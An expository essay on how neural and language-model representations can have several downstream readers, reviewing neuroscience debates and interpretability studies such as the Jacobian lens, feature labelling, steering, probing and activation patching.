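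People gave the barometer its scales, so it does not have original content. But Hacohen and Vishne claim that exclusivity holds for representations in general, and the needle seems to represent two things at once. They might answer that it represents only pressure relative to one scale and only altitude relative to the other. That is true, but both scales are always there, and reading one does not remove the other.

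We describe the barometer better by giving the needle two contents, a certain pressure and a certain altitude, than by combining them into one. The combined content would be false during the storm, and we would lose the fact that the needle was right about the pressure.

The argument for exclusivity seems to conflate the claim that each content has definite conditions under which it is correct with the claim that a vehicle can have only one content. The examples of errors and of "red or moving left" support the first claim, since they show that representing red differs from representing something else. But the first claim is compatible with a vehicle having several contents, and the examples do not establish the second.

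Neuroscientists may also not share the notion of representation on which exclusivity rests. Hacohen and Vishne base exclusivity partly on the philosophical idea of intentionality, the property of being about something, which Franz Brentano described in 1874 as direction towards an object. In a footnote, they acknowledge a 2023 study by Favela and Machery suggesting that neuroscientists do not necessarily think of representation this way. The argument begins with what neuroscientists call representations, so if exclusivity belongs only to the philosophers' notion, the two claims are about different things.

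Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, argue that the term is ambiguous because neuroscience is unfinished. Scientists don't yet know what form a successful explanation of perception or memory will take, so they can't say exactly what will count as a representation. If they are right, a strict rule about how many contents a vehicle can have is premature.

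Neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as light, so pressing on a closed eye can make a person see light. Scientists nevertheless say that these neurons represent light, not pressure. According to Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, this is because only the response to light relates to the function of vision. Their explanation still allows for a second content. If some other process used the same activity to stop a person from rubbing the eye too hard, scientists would have a reason to say that the activity also represented pressure.

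### Does content do any explanatory work?

Frances Egan also thinks that researchers' aims help to fix content, but she does not rely on exclusivity. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, she says that vehicles are real and that their relation to a stimulus or to behaviour is an essential part of the theory. In her view, calling the stimulus the "content" adds a "gloss", which helps people understand the theory but depends partly on what they want to explain.

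For example, a researcher might start by saying that some cells in the visual cortex represent edges. This description suggests where to look and what to test. After learning which cells are involved and exactly what drives them, the researcher may revise it. Egan argues that a content can help researchers discover a vehicle without being an essential property of it. She also points out that scientists want their theories to hold in environments where the original gloss would not apply.

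On Egan's view, several readers pose no special problem. A complete theory of the eye-movement command would describe what produces the signal, which cells receive it and how each responds. Given that theory, our predictions would be the same whether we said the signal had two contents or one content with two uses, so we could choose whichever description made the explanation clearer.

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) defends the opposite view, that content can be part of the explanation. He accepts two conditions that Egan sets: scientists must distinguish the states in their theory partly by content, and a natural relation, not the researcher's convenience, must determine that content. He argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques meets both conditions.

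Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Face cells in two areas of the temporal cortex responded according to a weighted sum of these numbers. The sum depended mostly on shape for cells in one area and mostly on appearance for cells in the other. Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell perform the same mathematical operation, so Chang and Tsao must distinguish them by what they represent.

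An obvious objection is that the cells already differ mathematically because they have different weights. Heemskerk replies that the weights explain nothing about recognising faces until we know what the 50 numbers measure. But Egan can accept this, because she already includes the relation between neural activity and the stimulus in the theory. The remaining dispute is whether that relation, or some part of it, amounts to content.

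Heemskerk proposes limiting content to what downstream areas can decode. He builds on the argument by de-Wit and colleagues that researchers should treat the rest of the cortex, not the experimenter, as the receiver. He argues that if no reader can detect a difference in a signal, that difference cannot affect what the system does, so it should not count as part of the content.

To illustrate this, he imagines a neuron that fires at 50 spikes a second for green and 100 for blue. Its targets respond to any rate above 50 as if it were 50. An experimenter recording the neuron could distinguish green from blue, but its targets could not.

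Now suppose another target does respond differently to the two rates. If we apply Heemskerk's rule to each target separately, the signal distinguishes green from blue for the new target but not for the original ones. Both kinds of target read the same component, the firing rate of one neuron. So treating the component as the vehicle does not guarantee a single content, because readers can differ in how finely they divide its values.

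Heemskerk asks only that a content be specific enough to test, and he doesn't require a theory to narrow the possibilities to exactly one. He thinks researchers should define the content in technical terms. In the face study, "shape" refers to particular arrangements of points marked on the faces, but "face" has no such definition, so he regards the claim that the cells represent faces as a gloss.

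Even in this case, no one has identified a reader. Chang and Tsao used the activity of about 200 cells to reconstruct the faces the macaques saw, and proposed that the brain decodes the cells in a similar way. Heemskerk says this proposal still needs testing. Until someone tests it, his rule gives only a provisional answer about what the cells represent.

### Applying four criteria

Pohl and colleagues set aside the question of what a representation is, and ask what evidence neuroscientists give when they say that a response represents a feature. They identify four criteria, which can show more precisely where the cases with two readers differ. Let s be the feature of interest, r the neural response and n any other features. H(s), the entropy of s, is the total uncertainty about s in bits, and a vertical bar means "when we already know". Three of the criteria can then be written as

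sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

A response is sensitive to a feature if it carries a large share of the information about that feature. It is specific if changes in the feature account for a large share of the changes in the response. It is invariant to other features if they make no further difference to the response once we know the feature of interest. Each measure runs from 0 to 1. The response must also be functional, meaning that the brain uses the information. This is a causal claim, so the best evidence comes from altering the response and seeing what changes downstream.

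Suppose in the two-neuron example X is either 8 or 12, Y is either 2 or −2, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each combination produces a different pair of firing rates, so the pattern has an entropy of 2 bits. The pattern always determines X, so its sensitivity to X is 1. X accounts for only one of the 2 bits, so the specificity is 0.5. Given X, the rest of the pattern depends entirely on Y, so the invariance is 0. The same values hold for Y. Pohl and colleagues note that a response sensitive to several features is specific only to their combination.

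The sum of the two rates is a much better representation of X. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 1, and Y does not affect it. (The invariance formula divides zero by zero without noise, but gives 1 with a little noise unrelated to Y.) The sum is also functional if a downstream cell reads it. The difference is an equally good representation of Y. The criteria therefore support treating each component as a representation with its own content when two readers use different components.

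Pohl and colleagues report, for example, that the responses of individual neurons in the primary visual cortex change with contrast, but that researchers can decode the orientation of lines from the population regardless of contrast. How downstream areas extract the orientation needs further investigation, so there is better evidence that the population's activity contains a suitable component than that a downstream area reads it.

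The criteria are less decisive when two readers share a component. Sensitivity, specificity and invariance depend only on the features and the response, so adding a reader does not change them. Only the functional criterion involves readers, and it tests whether they use information about a feature, not whether each use creates a new content.

Pohl and colleagues illustrate their criteria with a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. One neural response affects two readers, one that guides the decision to eat and another that helps the person name the apple's colour. If all the red apples are ripe and none of the green ones are, the response is equally sensitive to colour and ripeness. An experimenter can separate the two by introducing ripe green apples. If the response to these is the same as to any other green apple, it carries no information about ripeness once we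 know the colour. By these criteria, it seems to represent colour.

A consumer theorist could disagree. Eating an apple is worthwhile only if it is ripe, so for the reader that guides eating, the response might represent ripeness and be wrong about the green apples. The same response would correctly represent colour for the reader that names colours. The measurements also fit the view that the response correctly represents colour for both readers, and that the reader that guides eating relies too much on colour when judging ripeness.

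Learning might help to decide between them, at least on theories that tie content to a signal's history. The person could learn to eat ripe green apples through either of two changes. The response itself might begin to follow ripeness, which would suggest that its role in choosing food had helped to shape it. Or the response might continue to follow colour while the reader that guides eating learned to combine it with other signals, such as smell. One content with two uses would then be the more natural description.

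## How do the parts of a language model read one shared vector?

A language model takes a piece of text and scores every possible next word. Most current models are transformers, artificial networks in which many components read one shared vector and add to it. Anyone with a copy of the model can look up the weights each component applies to that vector, whereas neuroscientists usually have to estimate a reader's weights from recordings.

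The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a separate vector, called the residual stream, at each token's position. This vector initially encodes little more than the token's identity. The model then applies a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector and adds to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory for the layers.

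Attention heads read the residual stream and move information between positions. If h_t is the vector at the current position and h_s is the vector at an earlier one, a head computes

query = W_Q h_t

key = W_K h_s

value = W_V h_s

The better the query matches the key, the more of the value the head adds to the current position. Another matrix first converts the value back to the size of the residual stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work within one position. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by the result. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

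Each of these components is a reader with its own output-null dimensions. If the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and a head's key has 128, at least 3,968 dimensions have no direct effect on the key. The value matrix can have different null dimensions, so a head can select a position using one component of that position's vector and copy a different component.

Null dimensions can still have a small effect, because transformers usually rescale the vector before a component reads it. Suppose the vector is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and a reader takes the first number after the model divides the vector by its length. The reader gets 0.6. If another component adds 12 to the third number, the length rises to 13 and the reader gets 0.23. With thousands of dimensions, a single addition usually changes the length much less.

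### The next word and later words

The vector at each position must both produce the right scores for the next token and supply keys and values to attention heads at later positions.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. At the token "Jordan", the model retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago", though neither is likely to be the next word. When the model reaches "of", attention heads can fetch "basketball" from the earlier position.

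Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for such cases. Training might lead the model to compute features at one position that only later positions need (pre-caching), or later positions might reuse features that the earlier position computes to predict its own next token (breadcrumbs). Predicting the next token and helping later positions use different components of the vector in pre-caching, but the same component in breadcrumbs. To test these explanations, the researchers trained models without any reward for helping later positions. The results for ordinary text favoured breadcrumbs, but pre-caching increased with model size.

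The models that Gurnee and colleagues studied are much larger, and their vectors contain components that have no obvious use in predicting the next token. To find them, the researchers needed a method that measures effects on later tokens as well as the next one.

### The Jacobian lens

Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the residual stream affects what the model says, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

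J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative is a matrix that converts a small change in the vector at layer ℓ and position t into the change in the final vector at position t′. J_ℓ is the average of this matrix over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of text. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. Moving the vector along the "France" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "France" at that position or a later one.

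Averaging removes effects that are specific to one passage. Suppose a change along one direction raises the score for "France" by 0.9 in one passage but lowers it by 0.4 and 0.5 in two others, so its average effect is zero. A change along another direction raises the score by 0.3 in all three passages. Its average effect is 0.3, so the lens would favour this second direction.

To find out which words a vector is disposed to produce, the researchers calculate

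lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

The lens is a decoder, but it doesn't rely only on correlations. Its derivatives pass through the model's own components, so the directions it finds must affect something downstream. However, because the lens combines the effects of all the readers and averages over many texts, it can't show which readers respond to a direction, or whether any of them use it in a particular text.

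Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. The lens produced meaningful words starting about 38% of the way through the layers. In this model, about 25 lens directions were typically active at once, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream.

In one test, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" as the top word across a range of layers, then "edly", the next token, in the last few layers. An attention head reads the vectors that earlier positions have at the head's own layer. A vector can therefore hold information for later positions in the middle layers, before it represents the next token in the last few.

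Some attention heads seem to specialise in passing information to later positions. Gurnee and colleagues used the model's weights to identify the 1% of heads that most strongly and faithfully copy lens directions between positions. Switching these heads off changed the model's top choice for the next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads.

The effect was much larger when the researchers added a concept's lens direction to the vectors for a user's message, then asked the model whether it detected an inserted thought. The model named the concept 54% of the time with the specialised heads and 9% without them. Predicting the next word and passing information to later positions can therefore depend on partly different readers.

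### Sharing a position or taking turns

The residual stream can also alternate between messages. When the instructions named two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both often appeared in the lens at the same token. When one concept was present, the other also appeared 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if the two did not interfere.

The pattern changed when one task was to calculate 3² − 2. Fruit words appeared at "ook", and the answer, seven, appeared at "on". Of the cases where one task's content was present, only 9% also contained the other's, compared with an expected 29%.

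An attention head can use alternating messages more easily than a downstream reader of the visual cortex can, because the vectors for earlier tokens remain available. The head can read the fruit from one position and the number from another, provided the two positions have different keys.

### Replacing France

To test whether one direction serves many processes, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of two lens directions in the residual stream. If v_s and v_t are the directions for the original word and its replacement, and V is the matrix with these two columns, the procedure is

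c = V†h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Applying V†, the pseudoinverse of V, to h gives the amounts of the two directions that together best match h, and σ swaps these amounts. For example, if h contains 5 units of "France" and 1 of "China", the new vector contains 1 of "France" and 5 of "China". The part of h at right angles to both directions stays the same.

The researchers made the same exchange in prompts that asked for a country's capital, language or continent. After they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They also tested months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question per category and 12 word pairs per question. The intended answer became the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the size of the change raised this to 101.

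Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words. They tended to fail when the original word's direction was only weakly present. The model may represent small numbers along other directions, or calculate with them in a way that does not depend on lens directions.

The country results are good evidence that the vector carries one content with many uses. The processes that find a capital, a language and a continent all depend on which country the text is about, and one change to the vector caused the same kind of error in all of them. Even a consumer theory would probably assign the same content for each process, because each gives the right answer only if the country is France.

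It is less certain that these processes use exactly the same component. To show that they do, the researchers would have to change the vector in several neighbouring directions and compare the effects. Each prompt also contained only one question, so the test does not show several processes reading the same vector at the same time.

Gurnee and colleagues found similar effects for concepts that the text only implied. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but the lens detected "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the replacement worked 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

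Replacing "spider" with "ant" worked at layers about 17% earlier than replacing 8 with 6, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it computed the number of legs. If the "spider" direction contained some of the answer, 8, both replacements should have worked at the same layers.

The researchers also computed a vector for each implied concept without using the lens, by averaging activity over prompts that implied it. They then split each vector into a part that lens directions could account for and a remainder. The lens part typically contained 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens part constant. Most of the activity that a decoder could use to identify the concept therefore had little direct effect on these answers.

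### Processes that ignore the swap

Other processes use the same information without depending on the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" and "French" in the vectors for the accompanying question.

The model now said French when asked to name the language. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the pre-euro currency, it gave the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when told to, and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the passage. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, so decoding the name did not show whether a task depended on it.

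However, the researchers altered only the question's vectors. When the model continued the text, it could still get the language from the passage's vectors, perhaps even from the same direction. The experiment therefore shows that the tasks depend on different routes through the model, but not that they read different components of the same vector.

A test of line length gives stronger evidence for a different component, the attention heads. To continue a text with lines of limited width, a model has to track the number of characters so far in the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this number along a curve that occupies a few dimensions of the residual stream. Attention heads use this curve to compare the count with the line width.

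The 2026 study used 11 passages to test whether lens directions for numbers control the line break. The researchers swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the corresponding numbers in the sixties at every position. The table shows the results for one passage.

| Task, from Gurnee and colleagues | Where numbers appeared among the top three lens tokens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
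|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Nowhere | Line break in about the right place | Same line break |
| Give the number of characters | 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | More than 20 positions | F | S |

The unchanged line break is not very informative by itself, because exchanging number directions changes little if they are hardly present during continuation. But the line break still came in about the right place without them, so the process that produces it must get the count from something the lens does not detect. When a question requires the count, the model also represents it along lens directions, where other processes can use it.

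In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to output next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an implied intermediate concept fell to near zero. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements barely changed.

Without these directions, Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, than the unaltered model did. Anthropic's summary of the research is therefore too simple when it lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not need them.

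None of these experiments gives a clear case of one vehicle with two contents. In the country test, several processes use the same content. In the language and line-length tests, the same information reaches different processes by separate routes, so there is more than one vehicle.

In a more direct test, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model descriptions that imply a country without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked it to name either that country or a different one. When they removed the "France" direction from the earlier of the layers in which the lens works, the model could still name France, but it became about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing the direction from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks.

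The "France" direction in the earlier layers seems to identify the country in question, and the model can use this to avoid the word. In the later layers, the direction acts more like an instruction to say the word. These are better described as two vehicles that correspond to the same word than as one vehicle with two contents, a fact and a command, because the lens calculates a separate direction for each layer and different components read the vector at each stage.

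### What the weights show

If many processes use lens directions, the weights of many components should match them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a large set of directions that another method extracted from the model's activity. They sorted these directions into six groups by how closely each one matched a small number of lens directions, and sampled equally from each group. For each MLP neuron, they then found the direction most similar to its input weights.

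If neurons had no preference, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. The preference peaked early in the range where the lens works, with the most lens-like group containing the best match for up to 42% of neurons and the least lens-like group for 6%. MLP layers also amplified lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

Some of this match may result from how the researchers built the lens. They calculated its directions from the effects of changes that pass through the later layers, so directions that those layers amplify are more likely to stand out. This makes the match weaker independent evidence that the model has a special set of shared directions, though it does not make the match unreal.

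The weights of attention heads also matched lens directions, much more strongly in the matrices that copy information (value and output) than in those that determine which positions the head attends to (query and key). Lens directions therefore seem to matter more for what information a head moves than for where the information comes from.

A head's weights can also suggest what it does. One head attends from words with British spellings, such as "colour", to the names of nearby Commonwealth countries. Its query matrix responds to British spellings, its key matrix to both spellings and countries, and its value matrix to words such as "Australian" and "Canadian". This head may help the model infer a speaker's nationality, but Gurnee and colleagues call this interpretation speculative because weights show what a head can receive but not how the model uses the result.

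### Replication and limits

Nanda replicated the study's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights are public. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. This makes it less likely that the results are specific to Anthropic's models. But Nanda is not convinced of all the more detailed claims about the directions' properties, and thinks some may not apply to other models.

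Nanda's commentary considers another explanation for the results on implied concepts. When the text asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might combine a general "Frenchness" with a direction for capital cities, without first identifying France. If so, replacing the country should work about as well as replacing the answer at the same layers. Nanda thinks the results from Anthropic's models make this explanation unlikely, but the two replacements worked about equally well for some of the prompts he examined in Qwen.

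Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens directions to a global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop this theory, call the swaps "an experiment that remains a dream for neuroscientists". In another commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors point out that a language model may not have clearly separate modules for a workspace to serve. Many of its circuits might receive nothing from the workspace, so "broadcast" may mean only that these directions have a broad influence.

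The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it can identify "blackmail" only from fragments such as "black". The researchers built an alternative that finds directions for longer words by averaging the model's activity just before each word would naturally appear. Using these directions to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But this method sometimes identifies the final answer too early and misses the intermediate concept.

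A list of words also does not show how the concepts relate to one another. If the lens gives "spider", "legs" and "eight", we cannot tell whether the model has connected the number to the spider's legs.

Nanda suggests that models develop consistent directions for concepts that many circuits produce and use, much as programmers write a standard interface for code that many programs share. A concept that only one circuit produces and only one other uses may not need such a direction. If he is right, the lens will be better at finding signals with many readers than signals with only one.

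## How should a feature or direction be named when it has several readers?

Researchers usually name a feature of a language model after the texts that activate it. They find a direction in the model's activations that seems to carry some information, collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and ask a person or another language model what the passages have in common. If the passages are all about France, the researchers call the direction the "France" feature.

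One way to find a direction is a linear probe, a decoder that takes a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers fit it to examples they have already sorted, so it finds only what they look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no sorted examples. It is a small network that researchers train to split each activation vector h into a few parts:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line gives the strength of each feature, and the function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The second line approximates h by adding up one direction for each active feature, where the directions are the columns of W_dec.

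Each feature has two vectors. Its row of W_enc largely determines which texts activate it, and researchers add its column of W_dec to the activations when they amplify the feature. The usual label describes only the row. The feature's effects depend on the column and on the weights of every later component that reads it, and the activating texts contain no direct evidence about either.

### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

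*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Neither the feature's inputs nor its effect on outputs is enough to explain it, but together they suggest that it promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

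The researchers compared three ways of labelling about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. In each case, another language model wrote the label. The first method used the texts that most strongly activated the feature. The second used the tokens that scored highest and lowest when they applied the unembedding matrix directly to the feature's direction. The third used the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified the feature.

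The researchers then tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five. In the output test, the researchers generated text while amplifying the feature, and then while amplifying each of two random features. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

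Labels from activating texts generally did better on the input test and labels from outputs did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30%. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually worked best on both. The researchers compared input and output labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label. The labels for the remaining 13 had no clear relation.

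Input labels also depend on which texts the researchers have. Some features seem "dead" because nothing in the data set activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and wrote prompts based on the features' outputs. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from MLP layers.

A separate study measured how often one feature does both jobs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They found each feature's 20 top tokens with the unembedding matrix, then calculated two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear among those 20. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculated

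P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where p is the probability of whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest, r is its rank, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in P. For a token near the top of a large vocabulary, the first factor is almost 1, so P is close to the token's probability.

High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model produce a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

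Later layers still read the first of these features. "School" is a natural continuation of "primary", so these layers seem to respond as if the previous word had been "primary". The input label is accurate for those layers, but it would mislead someone who expected the feature to make the model write "primary".

This matters for steering, in which researchers change a model's activations to influence what it writes. On AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The scores in the table combine how well the text expresses the intended concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows instructions.

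| Steering method, from Arad and colleagues | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, filtered by output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper claims a two- to threefold improvement by comparing the filtered features with AxBench's published scores. The gain over the researchers' own unfiltered run is smaller, at 86% for layer 20 and 21% for layer 31. The benchmark also pairs each concept with a feature, so removing weak features presumably removes some concepts from the average. Prompting the model still works much better.

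Later work also selects features by their effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not always the best for producing it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discards features that barely change the model's output probabilities before steering with the rest. Even among the remaining features, the share that did not respond at any strength tested ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at layer 36. Features late in the network are therefore not always easy to steer with.

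An output label describes the combined effect of all the readers on the final scores, not the effect of each one, so a feature that two readers use in opposite ways could seem to do nothing. Measuring only the next token would also miss readers that carry information to later positions.

### When a signal is available but the answer does not reflect it

If we name a direction after what a probe decodes from it, the name may describe information that the model's answer doesn't reflect. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight language models on 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a probe on the last token's vector was at least 96.9% accurate at recovering the answer that the premises supported. The models' own yes-or-no answers were correct only 35–52.5% of the time, when guessing would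 give about 50%.

Calling the probe's direction "the correct answer" would suggest that it controls what the model says. Ding and Zhang tested this in a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the direction reduced the difference between the model's predictions for paired questions by 96%, compared with 32% for a direction fitted to nonsense questions and almost nothing for a random one. Something downstream depends on the direction, but pushing activity along it changed yes-or-no accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Copying the whole vector from a matched question that agreed with common sense worked better, correcting 57% of 42 wrong answers.

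The same model was 98.8% accurate when it had to choose between two labelled options for which event caused the other, compared with 26.3% for an ordinary yes-or-no question. This may mean that different answer formats engage different readers. But the prompts end differently, so the final vectors differ too, and the comparison does not isolate two readers of one vector.

Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the question's format partly determines the label the probe learns, and a probe fitted to one wording often did much worse on another. Calling the direction "the answer that the premises support" may therefore overstate what it represents.

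Attempts to erase knowledge from models show a similar split between ways of answering. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) reports results for RMU, an existing method that pushes a model's internal vectors for a topic towards random ones. After RMU, the Gemma model correctly answered 7.3% of open questions about the topic but 43.4% of multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options explains part of this gap. If the model recognised the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.434, so k is about 25%, still more than three times its score on open questions. But the Llama model's multiple-choice accuracy fell to 22.8%, no better than guessing, so models do not always keep the ability to recognise the answer.

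### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Researchers often test a direction by patching it, which means copying the component along that direction from one input's activations into another's. If the output changes as expected, the direction seems to carry the feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this result can be a false positive, because the patch may work by activating a dormant pathway that the model does not normally use for the task.

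Suppose three numbers describe a model's activity after it processes a film review. The first is 4 for a positive review and −4 for a negative one, but no later component uses it. The second is always 0, although a later component would respond if it changed. The third is 3 for a positive review and −3 for a negative one. The model classifies the review as positive if the second and third numbers add up to more than zero.

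The activity is (4, 0, 3) for a positive review and (−4, 0, −3) for a negative one. Suppose a researcher patches the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) from the positive review into the negative one. The two reviews differ by about 5.7 along this direction, so the patch adds (4, 4, 0) and the negative review becomes (0, 4, −3). The second and third numbers now add up to 1, and the model classifies the review as positive.

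The direction passes both of the usual tests, but the model never uses it to classify real reviews. Activity along it identifies positive reviews because of the first number, and patching it changes the answer because of the second, but only the patch connects the two numbers.

A researcher can detect this by splitting the direction into the part that the reader ignores and the part that it receives, then patching each separately. Here, patching either number alone changes nothing, because the first has no reader and the second is 0 for both reviews. If the model really used the direction, patching only the part the reader receives would keep at least some of the effect.

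In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion. They argued that the examples found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method, but agreed that these examples had helped the field.

The boundary may be hard to draw for a geometric reason. Suppose the activity vectors for two inputs differ by a unit vector, and a reader's weights form another unit vector at an angle θ to it. Replacing one whole activity vector with the other changes the reader's input by cos θ. Replacing only the component along a single direction has the largest effect when that direction is halfway between the two unit vectors, and it then changes the reader's input by (1 + cos θ)/2.

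At 90 degrees, replacing the whole vector has no effect on the reader, but the halfway patch changes its input by 0.5, so the patch's effect is entirely a false positive. At 60 degrees, replacing the whole vector changes the input by 0.5 and the halfway patch changes it by 0.75, so two thirds of the patch's effect corresponds to a signal that the reader normally receives. A search for the most effective direction will tend to find such mixtures whenever the signal and the reader's weights are not perfectly aligned, but rejecting all of them would also discard real signals.

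A successful match proves even less if researchers can use any function, however complicated, to translate between activations and the variables they have in mind. Such a function could look up, for each intended answer, a set of activations that already produces it. Every intervention would then succeed because of the lookup, whether or not the model uses those variables.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that each claim should match the kind of evidence behind it. A probe that predicts when a model will refuse a request shows that refusal is decodable. An intervention that makes the model refuse shows that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result identifies the mechanism of refusal, because other mechanisms could produce the same results.

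### One direction with three readers

Suppose researchers find a direction that is active in texts about France and label it "France". Three components read its layer. One chooses the language of the reply, one chooses the currency for prices, and one detects whether the user has asked a question. Their gains (the change in each reader's input per unit of activity added along the direction) are 0.9, 0.4 and 0, respectively.

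If the researchers push the activity by 2 units to make the model reply in French, the readers' inputs change by 1.8, 0.8 and 0. The label "France" describes the texts that activate the direction, but not these differences. "Reply in French" describes the first reader but omits the second. The average gain is 0.43, while the first reader's gain is 0.9 and the third's is 0.

The side effect may also go unnoticed at first. If the currency reader switches from dollars to euros only when its input rises by 1, a push of 2 units leaves the prices in dollars, but a push of 3 units raises the input by 1.2 and changes them to euros. Testing a steering method at one strength therefore doesn't show that it is safe at a higher one.

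The researchers could try to cancel the crosstalk with a second direction. Suppose this direction has a gain of 0.1 on the language reader, 0.5 on the currency reader and 0.3 on the question detector. Subtracting 1.6 units of it returns the currency reader's input to normal and reduces the language reader's change from 1.8 to 1.64. But it also lowers the input to the question detector, which the original push had not affected, by 0.48. To avoid this, the researchers would need to know the gains on all three readers before choosing a correction.

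Steering real models also has side effects. When Arad and colleagues amplified the "hair" feature too strongly, the model repeated the word "hair" until the text was useless. Another feature had "contact" as its top token, but amplifying it made the model write "lenses" where it didn't fit.

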